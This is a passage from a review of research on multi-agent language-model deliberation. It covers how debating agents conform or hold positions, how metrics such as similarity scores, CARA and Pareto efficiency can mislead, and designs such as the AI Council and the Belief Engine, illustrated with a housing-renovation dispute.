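The same model can look stubborn or compliant depending on when it sees another model's answer. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), pairs of models decided who was to blame in 1,000 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum, chosen because human commenters had disagreed about them.

In the simultaneous format, each model gave a verdict before seeing the other's, then had up to three more rounds to revise it. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 3.1% of the conflicts when paired with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in 0.6% when paired with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The paired models often agreed in the first round, so these rates understate how often models changed their verdicts when they disagreed. When GPT-4.1 and Claude initially disagreed, Claude changed its verdict about 83% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 9%.

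In the turn-by-turn format, GPT's apparent stubbornness disappeared. When Claude spoke first, GPT and Claude agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time, compared with 66% when they answered simultaneously. A statistical model fitted to all the discussions estimated that each earlier speaker who gave a verdict in a round multiplied GPT's odds of giving the same verdict by 8.7. One such speaker would raise the probability of a verdict from 30% to about 79%. The multiplier was 5.2 for Gemini and only 1.05 for Claude.

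When GPT spoke first, it and Claude agreed in the first round only about 40% of the time. They agreed more often when neither could see the other's verdict, so Claude may sometimes have moved away from GPT's verdict, although the fitted model doesn't show such an effect. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment once, and all three language models are now old.

Commitment to an earlier answer could explain GPT's behaviour. In the simultaneous format, it had already given a verdict when it saw the other model's, but in the turn-by-turn format it had not. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) measured something similar in newer models. Before stating an answer, a Qwen model assigned an average probability of 45.9% to the option it later chose. Once its own answer was in its input, the average was 93.0%. Collecting private answers first may therefore keep agents from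 being swayed by the first speaker, provided those answers remain in their prompts.

When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to give agreement more weight, GPT changed its verdict five times as often when paired with Claude and 18 times as often when paired with Gemini. But final agreement rose by only 3 points with Claude and 10 with Gemini. Models that answered at the same time sometimes swapped verdicts and still disagreed.

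When models reached agreement after a dispute, the overlap in the values they cited rose by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% when they stayed divided. Shared values may have produced the agreement, or a model may have changed its verdict first and then borrowed the other model's reasons to justify the new one.

### Moderators, length and a similarity score

*The Social Laboratory* tested the effects of discussion length and moderation. Two small Llama agents, one playing an evidence-driven analyst and the other an ethicist, discussed 362 topics from a debating forum under a neutral moderator. Extending the discussion from three rounds to seven raised the average similarity of their final positions only from 0.880 to 0.892, about 0.15 standard deviations.

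The score is a cosine similarity. A program converts each final statement into an embedding and calculates

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a and b are the two embeddings. The result is 1 when they point in the same direction. An embedding represents the subject of a text as well as its position, so two statements about the same housing plan will resemble each other even if one supports it and the other opposes it.

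In a simplified example, an embedding has only two components, one for subject and one for stance. The owners' agent has (4, 1) and the union's agent has (4, −1), so they share a subject and take opposite stances. Their similarity is (16 − 1) / (16 + 1), or 0.88. Real embeddings have hundreds of components, and the four-to-one ratio is invented, but the example shows that a score of 0.88 doesn't establish agreement. Schaeffer and colleagues had also found scores above 0.8 for many pairs of replies with different ideas. To interpret the score, researchers would need to know what scores agents get when they argue opposite sides of the same topic.

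*The Social Laboratory* also reports no significant difference in the spread of scores between contentious and less contentious topics. The test didn't compare how high the scores were, so it can't show that agents agree as much on contentious topics. If the score mainly reflects subject matter, there may be little difference to find.

A second experiment used a larger model and two agents with contrarian personas. Under a neutral moderator, their scores varied widely, so the measure does register some differences between discussions. A moderator instructed to build consensus raised the scores and left fewer discussions with low agreement. The moderator may have changed the agents' positions or led them to describe unchanged positions in the same conciliatory language.

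### Opinion questions and newer models

Qian's experiment supports the second possibility. Groups of two or three agents discussed 50 survey questions about political and social issues, such as whether university matters more for boys than for girls. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. The prompt for each turn included an instruction to seek common ground, an instruction to test the other's position, or no instruction about tone. The agent then wrote a reply, rated its agreement with the message it was answering, and answered the survey question again.

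The tone of the instructions strongly affected how much agreement the agents expressed. Depending on the group, they reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and in 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. A separate model that read only the messages mostly gave the same ratings, so the difference was also present in the text. Yet 92.2% to 96.6% of final survey answers matched the initial ones.

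Without any instruction on tone, 64.7% to 92.4% of these agents' replies already expressed strong agreement. In such groups, the agents agreed before the discussion began, as one would expect if the models shared a prior.

Qian therefore also instructed some agents to oppose the message they were answering. Of the recipients, 76.0% reported mild disagreement, compared with 25.7% in the original discussions. But only 7.7% changed their answer, compared with 6.4% without the forced opposition.

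Agents can become less attached to a position without changing their answer, a shift that a vote count would miss. Qian asked agents to rate their own earlier statement from 1 to 7 after reading either a peer's argument or neutral text of similar length. In exchanges where both agents mildly disagreed, Qwen's average rating was 6.74 after the neutral text and 5.81 after the argument. Inkling's average barely changed.

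These results are closer to the housing dispute than results from multiple-choice tests are, but Qian's agents had no personas and defended answers they had chosen themselves. An agent may give up an assigned position more readily, as many of the committed Claude Opus 5 agents did in the discussions that Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues ran. Different models and questions could also explain the difference between the two studies, so a fair test would run the same models with and without personas.

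Matched controls can also be used to study value disputes, but the numerical results don't carry over to such disputes. Hao and colleagues limit their conclusions to questions with verifiable answers, and measures such as the disagreement collapse rate are meaningless without a right answer. There is better evidence that order effects occur in value disputes, because Sachdeva and van Nuenen found them in moral disputes.

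An official could start from the union agent's first private answer and ask it again under four conditions: with nothing new, with the others' votes, with their votes and reasons, and with their votes and irrelevant text of the same length. Each condition needs several repetitions. If the agent supports the pilot equally often in all four, the others' arguments did not cause the change. If it supports the pilot mainly after reading the real reasons, persuasion becomes a better explanation, although the reasons could still be bad.

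In one of Qian's examples, an agent changed its answer after a peer pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the agent had not considered. Qian suggests that such changes were rare because all the agents worked from the same prompt and similar knowledge, so they had little to tell one another. A city ordinance that only the housing office's agent knows about would give the union agent something new to consider.

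## Checking the reasons and interests behind a shared answer

Two agents can vote for the same plan for reasons that can't both be true, or agree on a deal that is worse for both than one they overlooked. Several audits check an agreement against information such as the agents' explanations, hidden interests or private preferences. Audits that use explanations share a weakness, because the reason an agent writes down isn't necessarily what caused its answer. Freedman and Toni, for example, found that the attribute a model named as most important often wasn't the one that best explained its choices.

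### Medical agents that agree on the answer

*The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) describes three agents that all recommend atropine for a patient with a slow heartbeat. One says the drug stimulates a receptor, another that it blocks a different receptor, and the third that it inhibits an enzyme. A vote would show full agreement, although at most one of these explanations is right.

The CARA (Cross-Agent Reasoning Alignment) audit keeps only the agents that gave the majority answer and splits their explanations into steps. It compares every step in one explanation with every step in another. If a program trained to spot contradictions assigns a pair of steps a contradiction probability above 0.7, the pair scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the cosine similarity of the steps' embeddings. Each step keeps its highest score. CARA averages these scores in both directions and rescales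 the result to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose the union's agent gives two steps, whose best matches score 0.9 and 0.5, and the owners' agent gives one step, whose best match scores 0.9. The union's side averages 0.7 and the owners' side 0.9, so the pair scores 0.8, or 0.9 after rescaling. A pair can therefore score highly even if half of one explanation has no close match in the other.

Wang and Yang also report a contradiction rate, the share of steps whose best match is a contradiction. Under their definition, a step counts only if it contradicts every step in the other explanation, because any step it didn't contradict would be a better match. If one agent writes that tenants may return and the other that they may not, the rate doesn't include this conflict as long as each explanation also has a step about building costs that contradicts nothing in the other.

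Three copies of a Qwen model answered 500 four-option exam questions from MedQA and 499 questions from MedThink-Bench, which usually offers more than four options. They answered each question alone, then again after reading one another's responses.

| | Contradiction rate | Similarity of steps |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, ordinary debate | 10.4% → 3.5% | 0.801 → 0.787 |
| MedThink-Bench, ordinary debate | 14.4% → 5.4% | 0.801 → 0.769 |
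| MedQA, grounded debate | 11.7% → 9.8% | 0.835 → 0.912 |
| MedThink-Bench, grounded debate | 13.7% → 12.7% | 0.836 → 0.914 |

In ordinary debate, accuracy hardly changed. Contradictions became rarer, but the agents' reasoning also became less similar. Wang and Yang call this combination the consistency illusion.

Contradictions may have fallen partly because some questions could no longer be scored. CARA can score a question only when at least two agents give the same answer, and after ordinary debate about 15% of MedQA questions had no such pair, up from 0.4%. If every missing question counted as a complete contradiction, the rate would be 18.2% instead of 3.5%. Missing questions are less likely to explain the fall in the overall CARA score on MedThink-Bench, because they would have to average about 0.98 to bring it back to the level of agents that never debated. On MedQA, debate had no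 clear effect on the overall score.

The prompts may also have contributed. The last request in ordinary debate was for an answer, without a reminder to think step by step. In a sample of 100 MedThink-Bench questions, 5% of the agreeing agents then wrote no usable reasoning.

It is also unclear how well CARA measures reasoning, and a high score is weak evidence that two agents reason alike. Three medically trained annotators rated 50 pairs of agreeing agents from 1 to 5, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.26 with the CARA scores. Pairs of agents that gave different answers still scored between 0.83 and 0.95, because medical explanations share so much vocabulary. Cases like atropine are probably unusual, though, since the annotators gave even the third of pairs with the lowest CARA scores an average of 4.00, which the rating guide describes as substantially aligned.

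In the grounded version of the debate, each agent had to support every claim with a medical fact and say whether it accepted the other agents' claims. Similarity rose, but among the 50 lowest-scoring correct answers on MedQA, the number based on contradictory premises also rose, from 2 to 12. Wang and Yang think the format exposed contradictions that vaguer prose had hidden.

### When different reasons are a good sign

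Under ordinary debate, 23 of those 50 low-scoring answers came from agents whose reasoning differed but did not conflict. Wang and Yang classify this pattern as a severe failure, but Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, treat it as a sign that a conclusion is robust.

Wawer and Chudziak used 600 comments from a hate-speech collection that preserves each human annotator's ratings. Five agents running on one model decided whether to keep or remove each comment. The agents were instructed to consider harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. The researchers then sorted the comments by whether the agents gave similar explanations and whether they made the same decision.

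| Explanations | Decisions | Comments | Mean human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | 118 | 0.351 |
| Similar | Same | 24 | 0.638 |
| Different | Different | 382 | 0.751 |
| Similar | Different | 76 | 0.782 |

The agents agreed on 142 comments but gave different reasons on 118 of them, and people disagreed least about those 118. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) repeated the study with 1,000 comments. The agents reached the same decision for different reasons on 197 of them, and human disagreement was again lowest there, at 0.34.

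This supports treating different reasons as corroboration, but some of the difference came from the instructions. An agent told to consider the law and one told to consider harm will write different explanations even if both based their decision on the same insult. In the larger study, four matching decisions out of five counted as agreement, so the "same" group could include cases with one dissenter. Wawer and Chudziak also warn that the explanations may be rationalisations written to fit a decision, and that agents sharing a model may share its blind spots.

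Their agents had not read one another's decisions. Agreement for different reasons is better evidence when the agents decided separately and their reasons could all be true. For example, the phased pilot can satisfy both the neighbours' agent, which supports it because it spreads out the noise, and the construction firm's agent, which supports it because a smaller site needs fewer crews.

But the union's agent may support the pilot because it expects every tenant to return, while the owners' agent expects to let the renovated flats to new tenants at higher rents. No plan can meet both expectations, yet a contradiction detector might miss the conflict because one explanation is about housing and the other is about revenue. Similarity scores, like the Deliberative Reason Index, can show that reasons differ but not whether they are compatible.

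An official could look for such conflicts by asking each agent what would make it withdraw its support. If the union's agent would withdraw without a right to return and the owners' agent would withdraw with one, the shared vote has only postponed the dispute. An agent's reply may not match how it would vote, so the official should also collect votes on the plan with and without the clause.

### Negotiations with known interests

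Researchers don't need to rely on explanations if they decide in advance what each agent wants. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) created 40 negotiations over job offers and supplier contracts. Each agent had a private table showing how many points it would earn from each possible term. Each negotiation covered five issues with five options each, giving 3,125 possible deals. The agents had opposite interests on one issue and identical interests on another. They could both gain by trading concessions on two more, with each giving way on the issue it cared about less. The fifth issue mattered little to either agent.

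A deal is on the Pareto frontier if no other possible deal gives one side more without giving the other side less. Suppose the union's agent and the owners' agent have to settle how long the building work lasts and who pays the tenants' moving costs. Both want the work to finish sooner.

| Deal | Union's points | Owners' points |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months, owners pay | 100 | 30 |
| 12 months, costs shared | 70 | 65 |
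| 12 months, tenants pay | 40 | 100 |
| 18 months, owners pay | 60 | 0 |
| 18 months, costs shared | 30 | 35 |
| 18 months, tenants pay | 0 | 70 |

The three 12-month deals are on the frontier. If the union's agent assumes that the owners want more time and offers 18 months with shared costs, the deal sounds like a fair compromise, but both sides would gain far more by sharing costs over 12 months. A deal on the frontier isn't necessarily fair, since two of the 12-month deals are lopsided.

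In the experiment, 96.2% of the 160 pairs reached a deal, after about six turns on average. Only one of the 154 deals (0.7%) was on the frontier, and 76.6% of the deals missed the best option on the issue where the agents' interests coincided. The average deal lost 20.5% of the points the two sides could have earned together.

The frontier is a demanding standard, so these figures should be compared with chance. A random choice among the deals acceptable to both sides would reach the frontier 1.1% of the time and miss the best option on the shared issue 75.2% of the time. The agents did no better on either measure, though they lost slightly less than the 24.1% of joint points that random deals lose. Their 76.6% miss rate includes deals that were only one step short of the best option on the shared issue.

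Deception explains little of the loss, which was 19.5% when the agents had to describe their priorities truthfully and 21.6% when they could mislead. A better explanation is that the agents misjudged what the other side wanted. When Li, Chen and colleagues had a model reread each transcript from a negotiator's position, it identified the partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, while guessing would be right 20% of the time.

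They then gave the same transcripts to an uninvolved reader with its own table of points. The reader identified the partner's top priority in 66.6% of cases when its own table matched the partner's and in 51.6% when its priorities were reversed. It evidently attributed some of its own priorities to the partner. One model answered all these questions, so other models may do this less.

The study shows that a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that the agreements serve the parties. It doesn't establish that agents are worse than people, because no people took part in these negotiations and human negotiators also tend to assume conflict where interests coincide. A city official doesn't have a table of residents' true interests, but could test the agents with invented interests before the real simulation and check whether they find one that two groups share.

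### Private preferences and later conversations

Agents' privately stated preferences are a weaker standard than assigned points, but researchers can collect them in almost any simulation. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) instructed some agents to lean one way on topics such as taxes, remote work and soft drinks. They surveyed each agent alone about its preference and its openness to changing its mind. The agents then talked in pairs, and another model rated their final agreement from 1 to 5.

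With a Gemma model, average agreement fell from 3.76 for pairs with identical preferences to 1.90 for pairs at opposite ends of the scale. Agents with opposed preferences mostly disagreed, which is evidence against any general claim that agents agree whatever their starting positions.

Closer comparisons matched expectations less well. Among the most opposed pairs, the least open agents agreed the most, when they should have agreed the least. Pairs that shared a strong liking averaged 4.8, compared with 2.6 for pairs that shared a strong dislike. Agreement bias might explain this gap, because it would make agents less willing to join in criticism.

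Mooney and colleagues also report that telling agents to take a firm stance raised agreement between the most opposed pairs by 0.20 points. This result is hard to interpret because their appendix describes the instruction as an indirect cue, such as calling the agent a liberal Democrat, and the comparison group included agents told more explicitly to support or oppose something. In Shao's replays, by contrast, telling agents to defend their answers reduced consensus.

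Of nine open models with up to 12 billion parameters, five passed the broad test on preferences and seven passed the broad test on openness, but no more than one passed any of the four finer tests. The expected results come from theories of human behaviour, and real people might fail some of these tests too. The ratings also describe what the agents said to each other. Qian found that agents' expressed agreement can change a lot while their answers stay the same, so two agents with opposed preferences may receive a high rating without having changed those preferences.

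### Measuring how a group reached its answer

Pitre and colleagues, at Virginia Tech, score the discussion as well as its result. After each round, every agent states a stance from −2 to 2, and another model scores its reasoning from 0 to 1. The engagement score is the average of

reasoning score × size of the change in stance.

Responsiveness gives credit for changes that bring an agent closer to the average stance the others held in the previous round, again weighted by the reasoning score. To measure unequal influence, Pitre and colleagues count how often the others move towards an agent's earlier stance. If p_a is agent a's share of this influence in a group of A agents, then

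influence asymmetry = 1 + (Σ p_a ln p_a) / ln A.

The result is 0 when all agents have equal influence and 1 when one agent has all of it. For three agents with 80%, 10% and 10% of the influence, it is 0.42. A fourth measure, balance, is low when most of the convergence happens in one round or when the group swings back and forth.

Conformity can score well on these measures. Suppose the union's agent moves from −2 to 1, towards the rest of the group, with a reasoning score of 0.8. That counts as engaged and responsive whether the agent was persuaded, gave in, or moved without reading the others' messages. But if the housing office's agent wins everyone over by citing the city ordinance, influence asymmetry rises although nothing has gone wrong. The reasoning score is the main safeguard, but it measures how well an agent justified its new stance, not what caused the change.

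The measures do detect crude sycophancy. When Pitre and colleagues instructed agents to agree without evidence, engagement fell by 64% and responsiveness by 31%. They also showed people pairs of transcripts on city planning or politics and asked which was the better deliberation. The combined measures matched the annotators' choice in 70% to 75% of comparisons, compared with 51% to 57% for the presence of consensus. Part of that advantage comes from the study design, because annotators were told to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence.

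On questions with a known answer, groups with high scores corrected an initially wrong majority in 74% of cases, compared with 40% for groups with low scores. Some of this difference follows from how the scores are defined, since a group can correct a wrong majority only if agents change their answers, and such changes also raise the engagement score.

Groups running on one model scored better on measures of the result. In political debates, they averaged 0.94 for stability, the share of agents with no incentive to change their final stance, compared with 0.78 for mixed-model groups. But their balance was lower, at 0.12 compared with 0.20. An official who only asked the agents if they were content with the outcome would probably favour groups of similar agents.

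### Token probabilities and conviction

People may read an agent's high token probabilities as a sign of conviction. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) set out to compare these probabilities with the quality of the agent's reasoning and the accuracy of its final answer, in essay scoring, mathematics and factual questions. They report results only for essay scoring and none on accuracy, so the study doesn't yet show whether agents with higher token probabilities are right more often.

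In the essay experiment, one GPT-4o-mini agent argued for an essay's strengths and another criticised that case. A separate model rated their reasoning. The correlation between the ratings and the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) averaged 0.335 for the supporting agent and 0.177 for the critic. Someone using the log-probabilities to compare a response that had a severe fault, such as invented evidence, with one that didn't would identify the faulty one about 80% of the time for the supporter and 63% for the critic. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

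These figures are probably too high, because each comes from the best of many ways to summarise the log-probabilities. The best summary also differed between sets of essays. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), the supporter's ratings most closely tracked the median over the whole response on one set and the range over the first three tokens on another. Three tokens are too few to contain an argument, so the range may reflect how a response opens rather than how convinced the agent is.

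The critic's tokens were also about 0.05 less probable through the middle of its responses. Keramati and colleagues suggest that this is because a critic has more possible things to say. If so, an agent that objects to the plan, such as the union's, could look less convinced than one that endorses it, only because its next words are harder to predict.

Looking only at the token that states the final answer avoids this problem but creates another. Hao and colleagues point out that the model produces this token after its reasoning, so the token's probability depends on what the agent has already written. It doesn't measure how uncertain the agent was beforehand. An agent that has just written three sentences in favour of the pilot will give "support" a high probability, even if it could as easily have argued against the pilot.

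An agent can also keep assigning a high probability to its answer while its support for its own argument weakens. In Qian's opinion discussions, a peer's objection raised the probability of the option an agent already held by only 3.0 percentage points for Qwen and lowered it by only 1.3 points for Inkling. Yet Qwen rated its own earlier statement lower after such objections. Qian describes these numbers as responses to a particular context, not lasting beliefs.

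Asking agents how sure they are may not work any better. In the negotiations with hidden point tables, the average stated confidence was 0.537 when a model had correctly identified the other side's top priority and 0.520 when it had not.

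## Designs meant to preserve disagreement

The audits described so far look for hidden conflict after a simulation ends. Other researchers have tried to keep agents from losing their disagreements during the simulation. Some designs have agents judge the options separately, some use a program outside the language model to compute each agent's stance, and some report a failure to agree as an outcome. All of these designs risk producing disagreement that the simulated people don't have.

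### The AI Council

In Sela's AI Council, three agents each argue for one of three policy options through rounds of proposals, critiques and replies. Seven evaluators then rank the options separately, each judging them by one assigned value, such as security or pragmatism. In an optional last step, a larger model checks whether each evaluator's reasoning fits its assigned value.

Sela ran 120 deliberations, half on child welfare and half on a city's housing shortage. For each question, one model with 7 billion parameters played every agent in 25 runs, and seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters shared the roles in the other 35. If v evaluators choose the most popular option, then

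first-choice concentration = (v − 7/3) / (7 − 7/3).

Concentration is 100% when all seven votes go to one option and 14.3% when the leading option gets three, the lowest possible number. With different models, concentration fell from 70.9% to 46.1% on child welfare and from 46.0% to 22.9% on housing. The leading option lost about one of the seven votes on each question, going from 5.6 to 4.5 on child welfare and from 4.5 to 3.4 on housing.

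Evaluators choosing at random would average 28.8%, and the mixed groups scored lower than that on housing. A low score is therefore not evidence that evaluators applied their values. Their votes weren't random, though, since most evaluators usually made the same choice from run to run.

On child welfare, an intensive family-support programme won all 25 single-model runs and 32 of the 35 mixed runs. Rewriting the options to sound equally appealing left concentration at 48.6%, and Sela concludes that persuasion during the debate caused the remaining agreement. But the evaluators read a debate in every version, and they may have preferred that programme even without it. A version without the debate would separate the two explanations.

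### Weighting votes by coherence

To check an evaluator's reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 reads the definition of the evaluator's value and the evaluator's explanation, but not its vote, and gives a coherence score from 0 to 1. An evaluator's first choice normally earns 2 points and its second choice 1. The weighted count multiplies these points by the evaluator's coherence score.

Weighting lowered concentration on child welfare from 46.1% to 40.8% but raised it on housing from 22.9% to 26.6%. The effect depends on whether the more coherent evaluators support the favourite. On child welfare, the pragmatism and simplicity evaluators mostly supported it, but their coherence scores averaged only 0.59 and 0.61. The performance evaluator averaged 0.91 and supported the favourite in only 49% of runs. If the first two vote for the favourite and the third votes against it, weighting reduces the favourite's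 share of their votes from 67% to 57%.

On housing, the two most coherent evaluators usually agreed with each other:

| Value | Usual first choice (share of votes) | Mean coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Deregulation (74%) | 0.95 |
| Risk tolerance | Deregulation (74%) | 0.86 |
| Security (three evaluators) | Rent control (67%) | 0.72 |
| Pragmatism | Public housing (91%) | 0.63 |
| Simplicity | Rent control (49%) | 0.61 |

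Suppose one security evaluator joins the first two evaluators in choosing deregulation, the other two security evaluators and the simplicity evaluator choose rent control, and the pragmatist chooses public housing. Deregulation and rent control are tied at 43%, but weighting raises deregulation's share to 49%.

The weighted and unweighted counts produced different winners in 19 of the 35 housing runs, so the judge's scores for the reasoning can decide the outcome. A second judge, GPT-5.2, gave fairly similar scores, with correlations of 0.74 on child welfare and 0.88 on housing, but the scores may still partly measure how well a model writes. Sela recommends reporting both counts, which would at least show an official when the result depends on the judge.

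### Expected conflicts and failed revisions

Sela also listed six pairs of values that ought to conflict, such as security and risk tolerance. A pair of evaluators counts as trustworthy when both reason coherently from their values, whether or not they disagree. By this standard, 55.2% of evaluator pairs were trustworthy on child welfare and 44.8% on housing. On each question, only 34.3% of all pairs disagreed coherently, and the other trustworthy pairs agreed.

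The rate is so low partly because both members of a pair have to pass. About 80% of evaluators scored at least 0.6 on child welfare and 76% on housing. If that is the passing mark and scores are independent, both members would pass in about 65% of pairs on child welfare and 58% on housing. Pragmatism and simplicity, the values with the lowest scores, also appear in four of the six pairs. The rate therefore mainly measures how well small models keep to an assigned value. It is also incomplete, because a tie in the program's settings left creativity without its own evaluator, and the program used the risk-tolerance evaluator instead in three pairs.

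Before adopting the outside check, Sela tried three versions of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their judgements after anonymous feedback. When evaluators saw summaries of everyone's critiques, they switched to whichever option nobody had criticised, often one that none of them had originally chosen. Showing each evaluator only the critique from an opposing value also made its position less stable. When evaluators instead reread their own reasoning to check that it was consistent, none changed its vote in ten runs.

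Sela concludes that models of this size either keep their position or give in completely, but a vote can't show a partial change. Qian's newer models sometimes rated their own arguments lower after an objection without changing their answers. Still, the failures are a good reason to collect small models' final rankings separately.

### Values or models

The extra disagreement in the mixed groups could come from the assigned values or from the models' own leanings. Sela's design can't separate these two explanations because each model kept the same role throughout.

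Some of the evidence suggests that the models themselves affected how the agents behaved. Three evaluators had the same value, security, but ran on different models, and they behaved differently on child welfare. The one on Gemma consistently chose established methods, while the one on a Qwen coding model often drifted into arguments about performance. Mistral-7B also favoured public housing in more than one role. Public housing won 23 of the 25 runs in which Mistral played every role, and Mistral chose it in 91% of the mixed runs, where it played the pragmatist.

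The value instructions probably had some effect too. When Mistral ran all seven evaluators, an average of 2.5 still chose something other than the most popular housing option. Differences between models can't explain that, although random sampling could explain part of it.

Rotating the models between roles would be a better test. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) did this in a simulated social network in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*. With two models in the network, the model behind an agent explained 10.2% of the variation in comments per post, and the persona explained 8.6%. With four models, the figures were 31.7% and 5.6%. Every four-model run included both the model that attracted the most comments and the one that attracted the fewest, so part of the increase may reflect which models took part. Comment counts also measure attention rather than values.

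*Stable Personas* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. Personas explained about 90% of the variation in scores, and the choice of model explained at most 2.6%. But those scores measured how strongly agents expressed their personas, and the instructions had directly set that intensity to low, moderate or high. The two studies suggest that personas have the most influence when a measure closely follows the instructions, and that the choice of model matters more when the instructions leave agents' behavior open. A vote on housing policy probably falls between these cases.

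For the renovation plan, an official could run the simulation five times, rotating five models among the stakeholders' agents so that each agent uses each model once. If the union's agent opposes the plan in every run, the opposition comes from its role, though it may still reflect a stereotype of unions that all five models share. If the opposition instead follows one model from agent to agent, it comes from that model.

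### The Belief Engine

The Belief Engine, by Yang and colleagues, makes an agent's changes of stance traceable by taking them out of the language model's control. It processes each message in five steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate claims and marks each as for or against the proposition.
2. A classifier or a language model scores each claim's strength from 0 to 1. When two claims on the same side are nearly identical, only the stronger one counts.
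3. The program stores every claim with its source and keeps the discarded duplicates for inspection.
4. It calculates the agent's stance from the claims that count.
5. The agent's language model writes a reply from that stance, the strongest stored claims on both sides and the recent messages.

The fourth step adds up the claims, each with its own weight:

L = Σ p_i ln(1 + s_i w_i)

Here p_i is 1 for a supporting claim and −1 for an opposing one, and s_i is the claim's strength. The weight w_i is a (anchoring) for the seed arguments an agent starts with and u (uptake) for arguments it receives later. L is the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the proposition. The program converts L into a stance of 2/(1 + e^(−L)) − 1.

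Suppose an agent starts with one supporting argument of strength 0.8 and an anchoring of 1. Then L is ln 1.8, or 0.59, and the stance is 0.29. If the agent then receives an opposing argument of equal strength and uptake is 0.5, L falls by ln 1.4 to 0.25 and the stance falls to 0.13. With an uptake of 1, the two arguments would cancel out and the stance would be 0.

Near-duplicates count only once, so repetition has little effect. If four agents tell the union's agent that the city needs homes, its stance should move about as much as if only one had. Yang and colleagues confirmed that repeating equivalent evidence three or five times left the stance unchanged, but all their debates involved only two agents.

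The Belief Engine doesn't preserve disagreement by default. Yang and colleagues ran 150 debates between agents that started at 0.75 and −0.75, and a separate model judged their final positions from the text. The average final gap was 0.53 with the Belief Engine, compared with 1.12 when agents revised their own stance through a prompt and 1.02 when they could also retrieve stored arguments. The outcome depends heavily on the settings. In another test, a GPT-4o-mini agent that started at about 0.93 ended at 0.81 with the uptake setting at 0.2 and at −0.49 with it at 1.

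To compare the rule with people, Yang and colleagues replayed the arguments that 2,495 participants in DEBATE had received. They used each person's first private opinion as the starting stance and predicted the last one. The root-mean-square error was 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1, slightly lower than the 0.489 from predicting that nobody would change their mind.

One reason is that 1,379 of the participants didn't change their opinion at all. For the 542 who moved in the direction of the arguments they received, settings fitted to that group cut the error from 0.718 to 0.395. For the 400 who moved the other way, the error fell only from 0.737 to 0.662. Researchers can assign people to these groups only after learning their final opinions, so the larger improvement doesn't show that the rule can predict who will be persuaded.

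The Belief Engine records how the simulation's own rule changes an agent's stance. If the union's agent softens its opposition, the record lists the arguments responsible and the weight of each. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show what the language model would have concluded without the rule. The stance is also a single number for one proposition, so it can't represent support for the pilot on the condition that tenants may return, and an official would still have to compare the stored claims.

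### Sharing information but deciding separately

In *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, Wu and Ito (2025) propose implicit consensus, in which agents discuss a problem and then each choose their own action. Under explicit consensus, they instead vote and all carry out the winning action.

Wu and Ito tested implicit and explicit consensus in three simulations, in which agents responded to disasters, contained misinformation or contributed to a public good. In the disaster simulation, agents controlled drones on a grid with up to three fires or other disasters at once. Coverage, the share of disasters contained in time, averaged 0.952 under implicit consensus and 0.679 under explicit.

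This comparison favours separate decisions, because a rule that sends every drone to the same place leaves other disasters unattended. Even drones choosing at random achieved coverage of 0.754. The comparison with agents that decided separately without talking, whose coverage was 0.843, is a better measure of what discussion adds.

Wu and Ito also found that coverage was highest when the drones' choices differed moderately. Too little difference left disasters unattended, and too much made the response disorganised. In a simplified mathematical model, random differences usually made performance worse, so Wu and Ito attribute the benefit to the drones' distinct roles.

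None of these tasks was a dispute over values. Unlike drones, which can fight two fires at once, a city can't both renovate a block and leave it alone. An official could still use the same procedure, letting the agents exchange information and then collecting their final positions separately. People would then choose between those positions.

### Reporting that agents did not agree

Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, describe a system that treats a failure to agree as a result worth reporting. They designed it for policymakers, based on needs that United Nations stakeholders expressed. In the first module, the Agent Builder, a language model proposes which groups a policy affects and which values each group holds, unless the user supplies the list. The agents then debate, and the system reports how their proposals fare under several value systems, including the UN Sustainable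 Development Goals.

The debate follows formal rules. An objection must quote the argument it attacks, and an objection that nobody answers counts as conceded. The system uses the resulting graph of arguments to work out which proposals survive. Under these rules, the union's objection that the plan contains no right to return would stand until another agent answered it. In an ordinary discussion, the agents could stop mentioning it. But an agent that raised more objections than the others could answer might win by default.

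*KITA AI* describes ways to run the system, including on past policy debates, but reports no measured results, so it is unknown whether the Agent Builder finds groups that officials overlook. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say that later modules can't recover a missing voice and that the output is no substitute for consulting the population. For the renovation, the Agent Builder might suggest people who rent without a lease, but if it didn't, such people could still live there.

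In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried a related idea with people. Their tool transcribed a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability live and generated simulated comments from relevant groups that weren't present. Participants and facilitators said that the tool raised perspectives they hadn't considered, but that some comments were too general. The trial supports using simulated stakeholders to prompt discussion, but it didn't test whether the absent groups would have agreed with the comments.

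*EJAI* (2026), a design for disputes over data centres, keeps opposing positions visible by giving two personas the same evidence and setting out their exchange in a table. Its benchmark includes a measure called Non-Collapse. Wan and colleagues tested stubborn personas and mixed models, but neither reliably kept critical facts in the discussion. For future work, they suggest shared lists of evidence and checks before agents agree.

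### The costs of manufactured disagreement

A simulation that exaggerates conflict can mislead an official as much as one that hides it. If the owners would accept a right to return, an agent instructed to resist every concession could make a workable plan look impossible. In Shao's small classroom study, agents already disagreed more than the students did.

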